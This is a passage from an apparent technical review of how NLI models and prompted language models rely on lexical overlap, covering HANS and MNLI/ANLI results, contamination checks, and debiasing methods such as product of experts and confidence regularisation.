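| Reliance | Higher overlap pushes the answer towards "entailment". | More "entailment" answers at high overlap than at low overlap, with the label and meaning held constant |
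| Error caused by overlap | The answer is wrong and would be right with different overlap. | The same pair in two wordings, one answered wrongly and the other correctly |

A model can be sensitive to overlap and still answer correctly. It can also rely on overlap and be right, since this shortcut gives the correct answer for most entailments. A model can also get a high-overlap pair wrong for another reason, such as mishandling the grammar.

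Suppose researchers write each of 100 non-entailment pairs in two wordings, one with high overlap and one with low overlap. A model wrongly answers "entailment" to 30 of the high-overlap versions and 10 of the low-overlap versions. If it gets 8 pairs wrong in both wordings, then 22 are wrong only at high overlap and 2 only at low overlap. High overlap therefore adds a net 20 errors, and the 8 shared errors probably have another cause.

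### How to run the test

A test of a prompted model should include these steps:

1. Choose pairs with a wide range of overlap, and sort them by coverage and by label.
2. Record the probability of each answer word as well as the answer itself.
3. Correct the answers for the model's preference.
4. Report accuracy separately for each label at each level of overlap.
5. Repeat the test on pairs written after the model's training text was collected.

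*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) treats overlap above 0.8 as a cue for entailment and overlap below 0.2 as a cue for neutral. It also treats a hypothesis more than five words shorter than the premise as a cue for entailment. Short hypotheses often have high coverage, so a test of overlap should compare groups with similar sentence lengths to avoid confusing the two cues.

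To correct for answer preference, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use centred accuracy. They take each answer word's score (the logarithm of its probability), subtract that word's average score over all pairs, and choose the answer with the highest result. Here is an invented example:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all pairs | −0.4 | −1.6 | −2.2 |
| Score for this pair | −0.6 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
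| Difference | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

The uncorrected answer is "entailment", which has the highest score. But the model gives that word a high score on most pairs, and this pair raises the score of "neutral" well above its average, so the corrected answer is "neutral". Because the method does not use the correct labels, it cannot leak them into the result.

Centring scores with averages from HANS can hide the overlap shortcut, because every HANS pair has full coverage. If high overlap raises the score of "entailment" by a similar amount on all the pairs, subtracting the HANS averages removes that effect. The averages should come from a set with the full range of overlap, such as MNLI.

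Newly written pairs rule out contamination, but they can contain new cues, especially if a language model writes them. Proebsting and Poliak found that an initial "There" was a cue for the entailment label in hypotheses written by three language models, but not in SNLI. They suggest that the models copied it from an example in the prompt. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so having several models write the pairs may not remove such cues.

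### Results on HANS

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight language models on 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic and on a balanced sample of 3,000 MNLI pairs. Their few-shot prompts contained three examples from MNLI. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model and prompt | MNLI | Entailment pairs, by heuristic | Misleading: lexical overlap | Misleading: subsequence | Misleading: constituent |
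|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 85.6 | 96–97 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro, zero-shot | 76.2 | 78–89 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 49.4 | 49–58 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B, zero-shot | 57.7 | 62–78 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B, few-shot | 57.8 | 100 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, few-shot | 35.6 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4 correctly labeled all the misleading lexical overlap pairs and nearly all the corresponding entailments, so it did not follow the lexical overlap heuristic. BERT scored 16% on the same kind of misleading pair in 2019. GPT-4 did worse on the subsequence group, but three of that group's five misleading templates produce garden-path sentences, which people also misread. Without scores for each template, it is unclear how many of these errors come from overlap.

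Mistral-7B did about as well as GPT-4 on the misleading subsequence pairs, but it also rejected nearly half of the valid ones. Much of its success therefore came from a bias against answering "entailment".

The last two rows look almost the same on HANS but probably have different causes. ChatGLM3-6B scored 35.6% on the MNLI sample, close to the third it would get by giving the same answer to every pair, so its HANS scores are weak evidence about overlap. LLaMA2-70B scored 57.8% on that sample. Always answering "entailment" would have given it 33.3%, so it must have answered something else on at least 24% of the MNLI pairs. It did so on less than 4% of the misleading HANS pairs. This is consistent with reliance on overlap, although the unusual template sentences may have contributed.

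Another cue lowered GPT-4's accuracy more than overlap did in these tests. Yuan and colleagues also added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the MNLI hypotheses, and GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The added words lower coverage and introduce a negation, so either change could explain the drop. A strict reader might also answer "neutral" because nothing in the premise supports the added phrase.

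#### Asking the model to reason first

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this reduces reliance on shortcuts, but Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) found in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* that it often increased that reliance.

Mueller and colleagues tested ten models on 600 HANS pairs, using prompts with eight MNLI examples. Adding reasoning that described the structure of each sentence lowered accuracy on the misleading pairs for eight of the ten models. GPT-4's accuracy on these pairs fell from 64% to 58%, while its accuracy on the entailment pairs stayed at 97%. An early version of GPT-3 rose from 56% to 99% on the entailment pairs but fell from 82% to 2% on the misleading ones.

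Yuan and colleagues found that average zero-shot accuracy on the misleading pairs rose with reasoning for six of the eight models, but by more than six points for only one, LLaMA2-13B. Its accuracy on those pairs rose from 16% to 58%, while accuracy on the entailment pairs fell from 98% to 55%, so its overall accuracy stayed at about 57%. Reasoning made it answer "entailment" less often but did not help it tell the two kinds of pair apart.

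Results also differ for GPT-4 without reasoning. Averaged over the three heuristics, it got 84% of the misleading pairs right in the zero-shot test by Yuan and colleagues but only 64% in the test by Mueller and colleagues. The gap is too large to be luck, since the standard error of the lower figure is about 3 points. The prompts, the examples and possibly the version of GPT-4 differed, so a HANS score describes a model together with its prompt.

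#### When only the overall score is available

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report that GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS with a zero-shot prompt. HANS has equal numbers of both labels, so GPT-4o's accuracy on the misleading pairs was between 64% and 100%.

The exact split follows if the share of "entailment" answers is also known:

accuracy on misleading pairs = overall accuracy + 50% − share of "entailment" answers

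Min, Yang and Wein report that a version of BERT trained on MNLI scored 52% and answered "entailment" to 94.7% of the pairs, so it got only about 7% of the misleading pairs right.

They also gave GPT-4o each sentence together with its Abstract Meaning Representation, a diagram of the sentence's meaning. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, and the model answered "non-entailment" more often. That helps on HANS, where small differences often matter, but hurts on pairs that say the same thing in different words.

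*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small recent model, still scores close to chance, at 52.3% with a few-shot prompt. Some of the model's attention heads connect separated parts of a sentence, such as "who" and "saw" in "the banker who the tourists saw". Strengthening these heads by half raised the score to 54.9%. This suggests that some of the model's errors come from weak processing of grammar, but the gain is small and the paper does not split the score by label.

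#### The effect of scale

Before prompting became common, larger models trained on MNLI had already improved on HANS. Bandel and colleagues compared models of different sizes using the HEUR score:

HEUR = accuracy on pairs where the heuristic is right − accuracy on pairs where it is wrong

After one pass through MNLI, RoBERTa-base got 9.7% of the misleading lexical overlap pairs right and RoBERTa-large got 81.4%. Their HEUR scores were 89.7 and 18.4, respectively, although their MNLI accuracies differed by only two points.

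A lower HEUR score does not always mean better judgment. With six passes instead of one, BERT-base's HEUR score fell from 93.7 to 18.5, but its average accuracy over the two kinds of pair rose only from 50% to 53%. The score fell mainly because the model answered "entailment" less often, as LLaMA2-13B did with reasoning.

Size alone did not make prompted models reliable on HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% on HANS with a zero-shot prompt, then 60.0% and 73.2% as more examples were added to the prompt. Those examples came from the HANS training set, so the model may have learned something about the templates. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that HANS could still distinguish better models from worse ones among six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, the largest with 405 billion parameters.

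Most of these HANS results are for models that have since been replaced, so Bowman's warning about citing the failures of old models applies to them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested newer models in November 2026, including one that always reasons before answering, but on MNLI and ANLI instead of HANS.

### Removing words from MNLI and ANLI

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed certain kinds of words from both sentences in each pair and measured how much a model's performance fell. A model that still does well without words a person would need may have memorised the pair or be using cues in the remaining words.

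They tested eight language models with zero-shot prompts, along with versions of RoBERTa trained on NLI. Their measure R is the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (accuracy on the changed pairs − chance) ÷ (accuracy on the original pairs − chance)

An R of 100 means no loss, and an R of 0 means that accuracy has fallen to chance. For example, RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI was 87.8% with all words and 72.8% without nouns. With chance at 33.3%, R is 39.5 ÷ 54.5, or 72%. Where they had access to a language model's answer scores, they calculated R from centred accuracy. The results without nouns, in percent, were:

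| Model | MNLI accuracy, all words | R on MNLI | ANLI accuracy, all words | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
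| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every model that answered directly kept a share on MNLI at least 1.5 times its share on ANLI. Size made little difference, since the two OLMo models had R values similar to each other's on both benchmarks. Shuffling the words gave a similar contrast. The four models with downloadable weights kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and at most 27% on any round of ANLI.

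Grok 4.7 kept similar shares on the two benchmarks. This could mean that reasoning makes a model less dependent on the cues in MNLI, but the result comes from one model, and its answer scores were not available for centring. The model was tested on 400 pairs per task, so the standard error of its R on MNLI is at least 6 points.

Answer preference had a large effect on the results. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs, compared with 52% when it saw all the words. Centring raised its R from 22% to 49%, so about a third of the loss measured without centring came from this shift towards one answer.

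#### Memorisation does not explain the difference

MNLI is an old and widely copied benchmark, so contamination was a plausible explanation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for it in three ways:

- **Guessing a hidden word.** Qwen3.8-27B guessed 29% of the hidden words in MNLI and 27% to 34% in the three rounds of ANLI. They hid only words that did not occur elsewhere in the pair. When the model could copy the word from the other sentence, it guessed 56% of them in MNLI, so without this control a high overlap can look like memorisation.
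- **Scoring the least predictable words.** A model that has seen a text tends to find even its rare words predictable. OLMo 3 32B gave the highest scores to the first two rounds of ANLI, whose passages come from Wikipedia.
- **Searching the training text.** They looked for sequences of 13 words in the public training text of OLMo 2, an earlier version of OLMo 3. It contained 72% and 71% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI but 21% of those in MNLI. Long hypotheses from either benchmark rarely appeared.

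If familiarity with the text helped the models maintain their performance, they should have kept more of it on ANLI than on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared pairs whose premises appeared in the training text with pairs whose premises did not. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance. The average difference was 0.8 points.

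The search can miss paraphrased copies, and the training text of most of the other models is not public. *Lost in Inference* also found almost no effect of contamination on the benchmarks it tested, including HANS, ANLI and MNLI. A model's own answer about whether it has seen a benchmark is much weaker evidence. When Mueller and colleagues asked, the GPT models did not report having seen the test data, while Google's Bard claimed to know datasets like HANS.

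#### New pairs with and without cues

The strongest evidence comes from 368 new pairs that could not have been in any of the models' training data, because the premises come from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote most of the hypotheses. For 168 pairs they followed MNLI's instructions, and for 148 they had to avoid known hypothesis cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pairs consist of matching sentences from two versions of the same Wikipedia article.

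Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those where the labels matched the intended one. The ranges for the language models, in percent, were:

| Style | Accuracy, all words | R without nouns | R with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like MNLI | 98–100 | 50–75 | 42–59 |
| Without known hypothesis cues | 93–98 | 37–57 | 62–74 |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the other pairs. Seven of the models were also tested with only the nouns and verbs, and these kept less on the MNLI-style pairs. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes words such as "not" and "never", which carry many of the cues in MNLI's hypotheses. Memorisation cannot explain either result because the pairs were new.

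The models labeled 93% to 98% of the pairs without cues correctly, which shows that they can draw the inference when these cues are missing. Their performance on MNLI without nouns therefore does not mean that they use shortcuts instead of understanding when they see the whole sentences. However, the pairs are easier than MNLI, partly because pairs were excluded if the volunteers disagreed with the intended label. Most pairs were also labeled by only one volunteer.

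This experiment tests directly for hypothesis cues but not for lexical overlap. To find these cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a hypothesis-only classifier on MNLI. On the new MNLI-style pairs, removing nouns reduced the accuracy of all eight models less when the classifier was right than when it was wrong. On MNLI itself, this was not true of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest lexical overlap as one possible explanation for the accuracy these four models retain without nouns.

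One test would be to recalculate coverage without the nouns and compare R for pairs with high and low remaining overlap. The comparison would have to be made separately for each label, since a model that relies on overlap should keep more accuracy on high-overlap entailments and less on high-overlap non-entailments.

A model can also beat chance without the evidence because it learned the answers in training. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence they were supposed to use. A classifier given only the questions did no better than the majority baseline, so medical knowledge is a more likely explanation than cues in the wording.

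### Overlap inside the models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, studied models' internal representations instead of their NLI answers. Each test consists of three sentences, as in this example:

| Role | Sentence | Coverage by the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | People standing near a table with open pizza boxes. | – |
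| Paraphrase | Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes. | 6/11 = 55% |
| Distractor | People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes. | 8/9 = 89% |

A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With random distances, it would pass a third of the time. Rizwan and colleagues used 4,752 such examples from SugarCrepe++, a set of edited image captions, and 125,000 combinations from CounterFact, a set of factual statements. They tested every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and of two embedding models.

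The effect of overlap weakened in the later layers but did not disappear. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor usually names a different person or place. They did much worse on captions where only a property or relation changed, such as "open" to "closed" or "inside" to "outside".

Overlap also affected tools built on such representations. BERTScore, which uses embeddings to judge summaries, rated a distractor that shared many words with the document at least as high as the correct summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model gives to the summary, did so in 20%.

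In another experiment, Rizwan and colleagues changed one fact stored in a language model and then tested the model on unrelated facts. Its top answer changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edited fact and 49.3% of prompts worded differently. Unlike the distances, this result shows an effect on the model's output.

These experiments are good evidence of sensitivity, but they do not show that the models rely on overlap in NLI. A later layer or a written chain of reasoning could still use the difference between "open" and "closed", even if the two sentences have similar representations.

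### Overlap in figurative language

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven language models on 4,315 pairs from five datasets, most of which contain metaphors. They then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal words and repeated the test with the original labels.

They measured the edit distance between premise and hypothesis in characters instead of words, and a larger distance generally means less overlap. The results for the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-72B with a chain-of-thought prompt, were:

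| Dataset | Distance: original | Distance: rewritten | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6 | 24 | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| IMPLI | 12 | 35 | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| FLUTE | 24 | 37 | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Fig-QA | 27 | 36 | 85.2% | 80.6% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101 | 108 | 90.5% | 88.6% |

Accuracy was higher on the original version of every dataset, where the overlap was also higher. It fell most on Figurative-NLI and IMPLI, which had the largest increases in distance. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length affect the models more than metaphor does.

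The relationship is less consistent between datasets. Meta4XNLI has by far the greatest distance but the third-highest accuracy. Its sentences are about twice as long as those in the other datasets, so more characters can differ even when the share of matching words is the same.

In one pair, rewriting also changed the meaning as well as the overlap. "She was Channel's muse for seven years" became "She worked as a model for Channel for seven years", which no longer entails that she was Chanel's muse. The model correctly changed its answer but lost a point because the label stayed the same. Other rewritten sentences still contained metaphors.

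The accuracies combine both labels, so they cannot show whether the models followed the overlap shortcut. A model that did would answer "entailment" less often as overlap fell, making more errors on entailments and fewer on non-entailments. Two of the published errors show the opposite pattern. In one, the model correctly judged that the premise "And they felt it rising, rising" does not entail "And they felt the carpet rising, rising". When the premise was reworded as "They experienced the sensation of something increasing in height", which has much lower overlap, the model wrongly answered "entailment".

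## Training models to rely less on overlap

A challenge set can show that a model fails when overlap is misleading, but not whether the training data or the model's design is responsible. Researchers can test this by changing the training while keeping the design the same. If the failure disappears, the model was able to learn the distinction, and the original data caused the failure. Researchers commonly add pairs for which overlap suggests the wrong label, or give less weight to pairs that overlap alone is enough to label correctly.

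### Adding pairs like those in HANS

McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs, which made the training set about 8% larger. The new pairs came from the 30 HANS templates but included none of the test pairs. BERT and ESIM then correctly labelled at least 99% of the pairs in every HANS group, and SPINN at least 90%. MNLI accuracy rose by 0.3 points for BERT and ESIM but fell by 3.1 points for SPINN.

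Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the misleading lexical overlap pairs right, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. Its design was at fault, because it ignores word order and no training data could fix that. The other three models had failed mainly because of their training data.

However, the models could have memorised the label that goes with each template. To check this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six templates out of the training data and testing on those six. The table shows some of BERT's accuracies in percent:

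| Template left out | Correct label | MNLI only | MNLI and other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. → The lawyers advised the manager. | Entailment | 100 | 96 |
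| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | Non-entailment | 50 | 100 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 100 | 0 |

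BERT generalized successfully to the adverbs, learning to separate "probably" from "certainly" without seeing either template. With "unless" and "because", it rejected both kinds of pair. The two passive templates were left out in separate experiments, so the other one remained in the training data each time. BERT seems to have given every passive sentence the label of the remaining template.

On templates left out of training, BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on misleading pairs but fell from 98% to 73% on entailments. BERT therefore learned something general from the new pairs, but much less than the near-perfect scores suggest.

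Transfer to another dataset was also uneven. On the comparisons that Dasgupta and colleagues built from identical words, accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

### A few hundred altered pairs

Min and colleagues used far fewer pairs and made them from MNLI itself. They swapped the subject and object of hypotheses, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They then paired each original hypothesis, as the premise, with its altered version and labeled the pair neutral. Some labels were wrong. For example, "The buyer met the seller" does suggest that the seller met the buyer.

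Adding 101 pairs to the MNLI training data raised BERT's average accuracy on the misleading lexical overlap pairs from 28% to 46%. Accuracy reached 71% with 405 added pairs and 73% with 1,215, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. These averages come from 15 training runs for each set size and 100 runs on MNLI alone. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels brought no reliable gain, so the improvement did not come from unusual word order alone.

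As described earlier, BERT may have lacked the necessary grammar, or it may have had the grammar without using it for NLI. In the second case, examples of one construction should also help with others. The next table tests this by comparing how often BERT answered "entailment" to valid and misleading pairs, in percent, before and after training with the 1,215 swapped pairs:

| Construction | Before: valid | Before: misleading | Difference | After: valid | After: misleading | Difference |
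|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 100 | 59 | 41 | 86 | 11 | 75 |
| Relative clause | 99 | 67 | 32 | 89 | 17 | 72 |
| Conjunction | 83 | 55 | 28 | 66 | 19 | 47 |
| Passive | 100 | 99 | 1 | 67 | 87 | −20 |

BERT became better at telling valid pairs from misleading ones in the first three constructions, although none of the new training examples used them. This suggests it had already learned their grammar. It became worse with passives, accepting more of the misleading pairs than of the valid ones.

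One possible reason is that models learned a new shortcut from the added pairs and reject a hypothesis when its nouns are in a different order from those in the premise. A valid passive pair reverses the nouns, and a misleading one keeps their order, so this rule gets both wrong. The rule cannot explain the gains on relative clauses and conjunctions, because the misleading pairs there also keep the order.

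The swapped pairs also all have the same label, which may teach BERT to answer "entailment" less often. In another condition, Min and colleagues mixed swapped pairs with passive sentences, some of which were correct paraphrases labelled entailment. With 405 added pairs, overall HANS accuracy was 65% for the mixture and 63% for swapped pairs alone, and BERT kept more of its accuracy on entailments with the mixture.

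### Turning the baseline into a training tool

The second approach needs no new pairs. It uses a baseline like those described earlier to find the training pairs that overlap already solves. In the method called product of experts, this takes four steps:

1. Train a classifier b that sees only overlap features, then freeze it.
2. For each training pair, multiply the main model's probability for each label by b's probability for that label, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
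3. Adjust the main model to raise the combined probability of the correct label.
4. Discard b after training and use the main model alone.

Clark and colleagues write the second step as:

combined probabilities = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p stands for the main model's probabilities, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a pair has high overlap, and the two sets of probabilities are:

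| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, p | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overlap classifier, b | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Combined, after rescaling | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With the usual loss, the training signal for the correct label's score is 1 minus that label's probability. If the pair is an entailment, the signal is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 in ordinary training and 1 − 0.89 = 0.11 with product of experts. The main model learns little from this pair because b already predicts the correct label. If the correct label is contradiction, product of experts raises the signal from 0.75 to 0.94, which gives more weight to pairs that the shortcut gets wrong.

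He and colleagues, who developed the same idea independently, work out the two extreme cases. If b gives the correct label a probability of 1, the training signal is zero. If b gives every label the same probability, training proceeds as usual.

The method assumes that overlap is independent of the rest of the pair once the label is known. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this kind of assumption fails. They added an artificial cue to MNLI hypotheses, along with a marker that showed whether the cue was reliable. When the cue was marked unreliable, the main model learned to cancel b's answer and became biased against the label the cue suggested. It gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the roughly 33% expected if it had ignored the cue.

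### Two milder versions

Learned-mixin, also by Clark and colleagues, lets the main model decide how much to rely on b for each pair:

combined probabilities = softmax(log p + g × log b)

The weight g is never negative. The method is the same as product of experts when g is 1 and ordinary training when g is 0. In the test with the artificial cue, g fell to almost zero when the marker showed that the cue was unreliable, and the reversed bias disappeared. But a model can also set g to zero and learn the shortcut itself. A second version discourages this by adding a penalty when b has little influence. Clark and colleagues chose the size of the penalty on the test sets, so their results for that version may be too favourable.

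Confidence regularisation, introduced by Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, keeps every pair in use but makes the model less certain about the easy ones. A copy of the model, called the teacher, first trains normally on MNLI. If β is the probability that the overlap classifier gives to the correct label, the main model then learns to reproduce these targets:

target for a label = (teacher's probability for it)^(1 − β) ÷ sum of the same expression over all labels

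Suppose the teacher assigns 96% probability to the correct label and 2% to each of the others. The target for the correct label is then 52% if β is 0.8 and 94% if β is 0.1. The correct label remains the most likely in both cases, so the main model still learns from the pair.

The table compares BERT's accuracies in percent. Each method should be compared with the untreated model from the same study:

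| Study | Training method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| Clark and colleagues | Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| Clark and colleagues | Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 |
| Clark and colleagues | Learned-mixin with penalty | 84.0 | 66.2 |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.6 | 61.1 |
| Utama and colleagues | Product of experts | 83.0 | 69.2 |
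| Utama and colleagues | Learned-mixin with penalty | About the same | 64.9 |
| Utama and colleagues | Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 69.1 |

Product of experts gains the most or nearly the most on HANS but loses over a point on MNLI. When Utama and colleagues put the overlap classifier back at test time, MNLI accuracy recovered, but the poor HANS performance returned. The main model had relied on that classifier for the easy pairs during training.

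Confidence regularisation doesn't have this drawback, but not all of its gain comes from weakening the overlap cue. When the main model learned from the teacher's unscaled probabilities, with no overlap classifier involved, HANS accuracy still rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. The full method raised accuracy on the lexical overlap group only slightly, from 72.4% to 73.3%. Most of the improvement was in the subsequence and constituent groups.

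### Finding the shortcuts automatically

All these methods require researchers to know the shortcut in advance. *UNMASK* describes a program that searches for shortcuts. GPT-4o reads batches of MNLI training pairs without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as short code that can check any pair. The program keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate samples. From 625 suggestions it selected ten, three of which measure overlap, including one that checks for a Jaccard similarity above 0.4.

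The program then tests whether a trained model relies on each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the label, and the program measures how the model's probabilities change. Removing high overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average, and both BERT and RoBERTa met the criteria for reliance. The models may have been right to lower the probability for some pairs, because a human reviewer found that 5 of 50 rewritten NLI pairs no longer clearly had their original label. Some rewrites also removed several patterns at once.

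Finally, the patterns that passed serve as the features of b in product of experts. The results for BERT, in percent, are averages of three runs:

| Test | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| SNLI | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| HANS overall | 52.4 | 63.8 |
| Misleading: lexical overlap | 9.5 | 54.3 |
| Misleading: subsequence | 1.4 | 15.3 |
| Misleading: constituent | 5.3 | 29.0 |

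The three treated runs scored 37%, 51% and 75% on the misleading lexical overlap pairs. The gain is larger than the variation between runs, since the mean and spread of the untreated runs imply that none exceeded about 25%. But anyone who trains a single model this way cannot predict how well it will do. RoBERTa had less to gain because it already got 81% of these pairs right without treatment. With treatment, it got 88% right.

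*UNMASK* includes a comparison that makes the cause of the gain less clear. BERT still scored about 40% on the misleading lexical overlap pairs when the only features of b were single words associated with a label, which cannot measure overlap. That figure comes from one training seed, so it may be partly luck, but it suggests that much of the improvement does not depend on identifying overlap as the shortcut, and that making easy pairs count for less may be enough.

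### Better inference or fewer "entailment" answers

Some of these gains may come only from answering "entailment" less often. To check, the table compares how often BERT gave that answer to valid and misleading pairs, in percent, averaged over the three HANS heuristics:

| Study | Training | Valid pairs | Misleading pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Ordinary | 98 | 85 | 13 |
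| Min and colleagues | 1,215 swapped pairs | 86 | 62 | 24 |
| Min and colleagues | 405 swapped and passive pairs | 95 | 66 | 30 |
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 98 | 74 | 25 |
| Clark and colleagues | Product of experts | 65 | 29 | 36 |
| Clark and colleagues | Learned-mixin with penalty | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| *UNMASK* | Ordinary | 99 | 95 | 5 |
| *UNMASK* | Product of experts | 95 | 67 | 28 |

(The differences use unrounded figures. The acceptance rates for valid pairs in *UNMASK* follow from its other HANS scores. The paper itself puts the treated rate above 97%.)

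Every method widens the gap between how often a model answers "entailment" on valid pairs and on misleading ones, so none of them merely switches answers at random. But the overall shift away from "entailment" can be much larger than the improvement in telling the two kinds of pairs apart. With product of experts, the model trained by Clark and colleagues gained 45 points on misleading pairs and lost 34 on valid ones. With the same method, the loss on valid pairs was far smaller in *UNMASK*, so the balance between gain and loss depends on the overlap classifier and the training settings.

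Even a larger difference does not prove that a model learned more about meaning. An untreated model might already give misleading pairs a slightly lower probability of entailment than genuine entailment pairs, while labelling both "entailment". A stricter cut-off would then separate them without retraining. Researchers could check this by trying a range of cut-offs on the untreated model and comparing its best result with the treated model's.

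Results on other test sets also suggest that the improvement is narrow. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* applied product of experts with an overlap classifier to BERT. HANS accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, but accuracy fell from 65.4% to 64.2% on pairs that Nie and colleagues had selected because the words in them suggest the wrong label. The average score on four other inference datasets fell from 58.0 to 56.6. Accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.8% on pairs with antonyms, but those are contradictions with high overlap, so answering "entailment" less often would also raise accuracy there. Rajaee and colleagues found that such methods do not help with entailments that have low overlap.

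The approach is also limited when the shortcut works for most of the training set. Utama and colleagues found this when training models to detect duplicate questions on Quora, where overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80% of the training pairs. On a challenge set of questions with rearranged words, product of experts raised accuracy on non-duplicates from 10% to 50% but lowered it on duplicates from 97% to 71%. Confidence regularisation lowered accuracy on duplicates by only 6 points but reached just 20% on non-duplicates. It worked better after 2,500 pairs from the challenge set were added to the training set, reaching 77% overall accuracy on the remaining pairs, compared with 72% for ordinary training on the same data.

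## What a benchmark score shows

People usually read a high score on an NLI benchmark as a sign that the system can draw inferences. Whether the score supports that reading depends on construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability that the benchmark targets. For the paper, 29 reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks. They found that 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

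Construct validity is a concept from psychological testing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces its two core criteria to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). NLI benchmarks have problems with both. The 100 copies of BERT that scored almost the same on MNLI scored very differently on misleading HANS pairs, so convergent validity is poor. On SICK, a rule that used only human ratings of relatedness did slightly better than the median system in the 2014 competition, so a good SICK score does not distinguish the ability to draw inferences from the ability to judge similarity.

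### From "the baseline beats chance" to "the benchmark is invalid"

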